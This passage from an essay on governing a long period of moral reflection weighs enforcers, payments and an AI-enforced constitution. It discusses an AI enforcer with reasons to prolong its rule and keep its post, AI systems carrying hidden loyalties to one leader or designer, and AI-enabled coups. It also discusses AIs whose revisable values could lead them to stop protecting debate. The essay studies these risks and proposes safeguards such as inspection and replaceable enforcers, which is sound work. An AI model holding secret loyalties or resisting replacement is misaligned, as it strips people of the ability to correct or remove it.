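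A term limit binds a ruler only if his successor, or his own soldiers, will turn against him if he refuses to leave when it expires. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for up to six months, and for centuries they stepped down. In 44 BC Julius Caesar, who had an army and no rival of equal power, became dictator for life. Even a ruler who will leave on time has, in his final years, the same reason to grab what he can as Olson's short-sighted autocrat.

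AI could remove the soldiers' part in this. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders who wanted to seize or keep power illegally have always needed other people's help, and that these people could refuse. AI systems might not refuse if developers had built them to obey one leader. They might also have loyalties that nobody else could detect, or a few people might keep the most powerful systems for themselves. The paper's proposed safeguards include AI systems that refuse to help with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful systems among several institutions. Holding an enforcer with an AI army to a fixed term would depend on safeguards like these being in place before it took office.

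People could pay the enforcer to keep debate open instead of threatening it. To make up for a 1% yearly risk of a verdict against him, the patient ruler would need about 13 a year on top of his revenue of 40, which a rich world could easily afford. The enforcer that discounts at 0.1% would need an extra 400 a year, ten times its revenue.

The payment works only if the payer can withhold it, so the money has to be kept where the enforcer can't reach it. Independent judges would also have to measure openness. If they counted published criticism, the enforcer could license thousands of harmless critics. If they relied on expert opinion, as the Academic Freedom Index does, the experts would need to live beyond the enforcer's control. If a single enforcer had worldwide power, neither the judges nor the money would be out of its reach. With several enforcers, each could hold part of the others'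 reward.

Rewarding an enforcer for leaving might work better than rewarding it for openness. MacAskill once tentatively suggested dividing the universe among the people alive, which might give each person a thousand galaxies. An enforcer that could collect such a share only after the reflection ended would have a reason to let it end, though it might try to end it too soon.

### A constitution that AI systems uphold

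The last remedy is to have no human enforcer. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill describes how people could write a constitution, build an AGI that understands it and aims to enforce it, and give that AGI the power to do so. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that such an institution could resist all changes except those made in a few ways its founders had approved, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. A constitution could therefore make open debate permanent and allow everything else to be revised.

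In this arrangement the AI systems enforce the rules, and their designers decide how they interpret those rules. A designer who gave the systems a secret loyalty would control enforcement, and the constitution would have no force. Several rival groups would need to inspect the systems before handing over power, because nobody could force a correction afterwards.

The AI systems could also be more or less open to argument. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values can change in response to moral arguments. Such systems would be much more likely to aim for the true answer. But a system that can revise any of its values might eventually conclude that it should stop protecting debate. MacAskill preferred to let AI systems produce arguments while people made the judgements, perhaps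 with a gradual transfer of authority over a long time. The safest arrangement may be to fix an enforcer's duty to keep debate open and let it revise all its other views. Even this duty would need to be amendable, in case the founders had described open debate badly.

Ord suggested that people could require a large supermajority for choices that would close off many others. The same rule would produce Hanson's veto if it applied to ending the reflection. If three-quarters of voters had to agree, slightly more than a quarter could keep both the reflection and its enforcer in place for ever. A constitution could avoid some of this by requiring three-quarters for an irreversible act, such as settling other galaxies, but only half for replacing the enforcer. The enforcer would then have no reason to prolong the reflection to keep its job, and people could discuss its mandate without putting the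 reflection at risk.

This works only if a successor is ready and the old enforcer's AI systems obey the vote. The founders would have to settle both points before the reflection began, so they would be answering one of the questions Stocker thought they should leave open. They could at least make it one of the first questions reviewed during the reflection.
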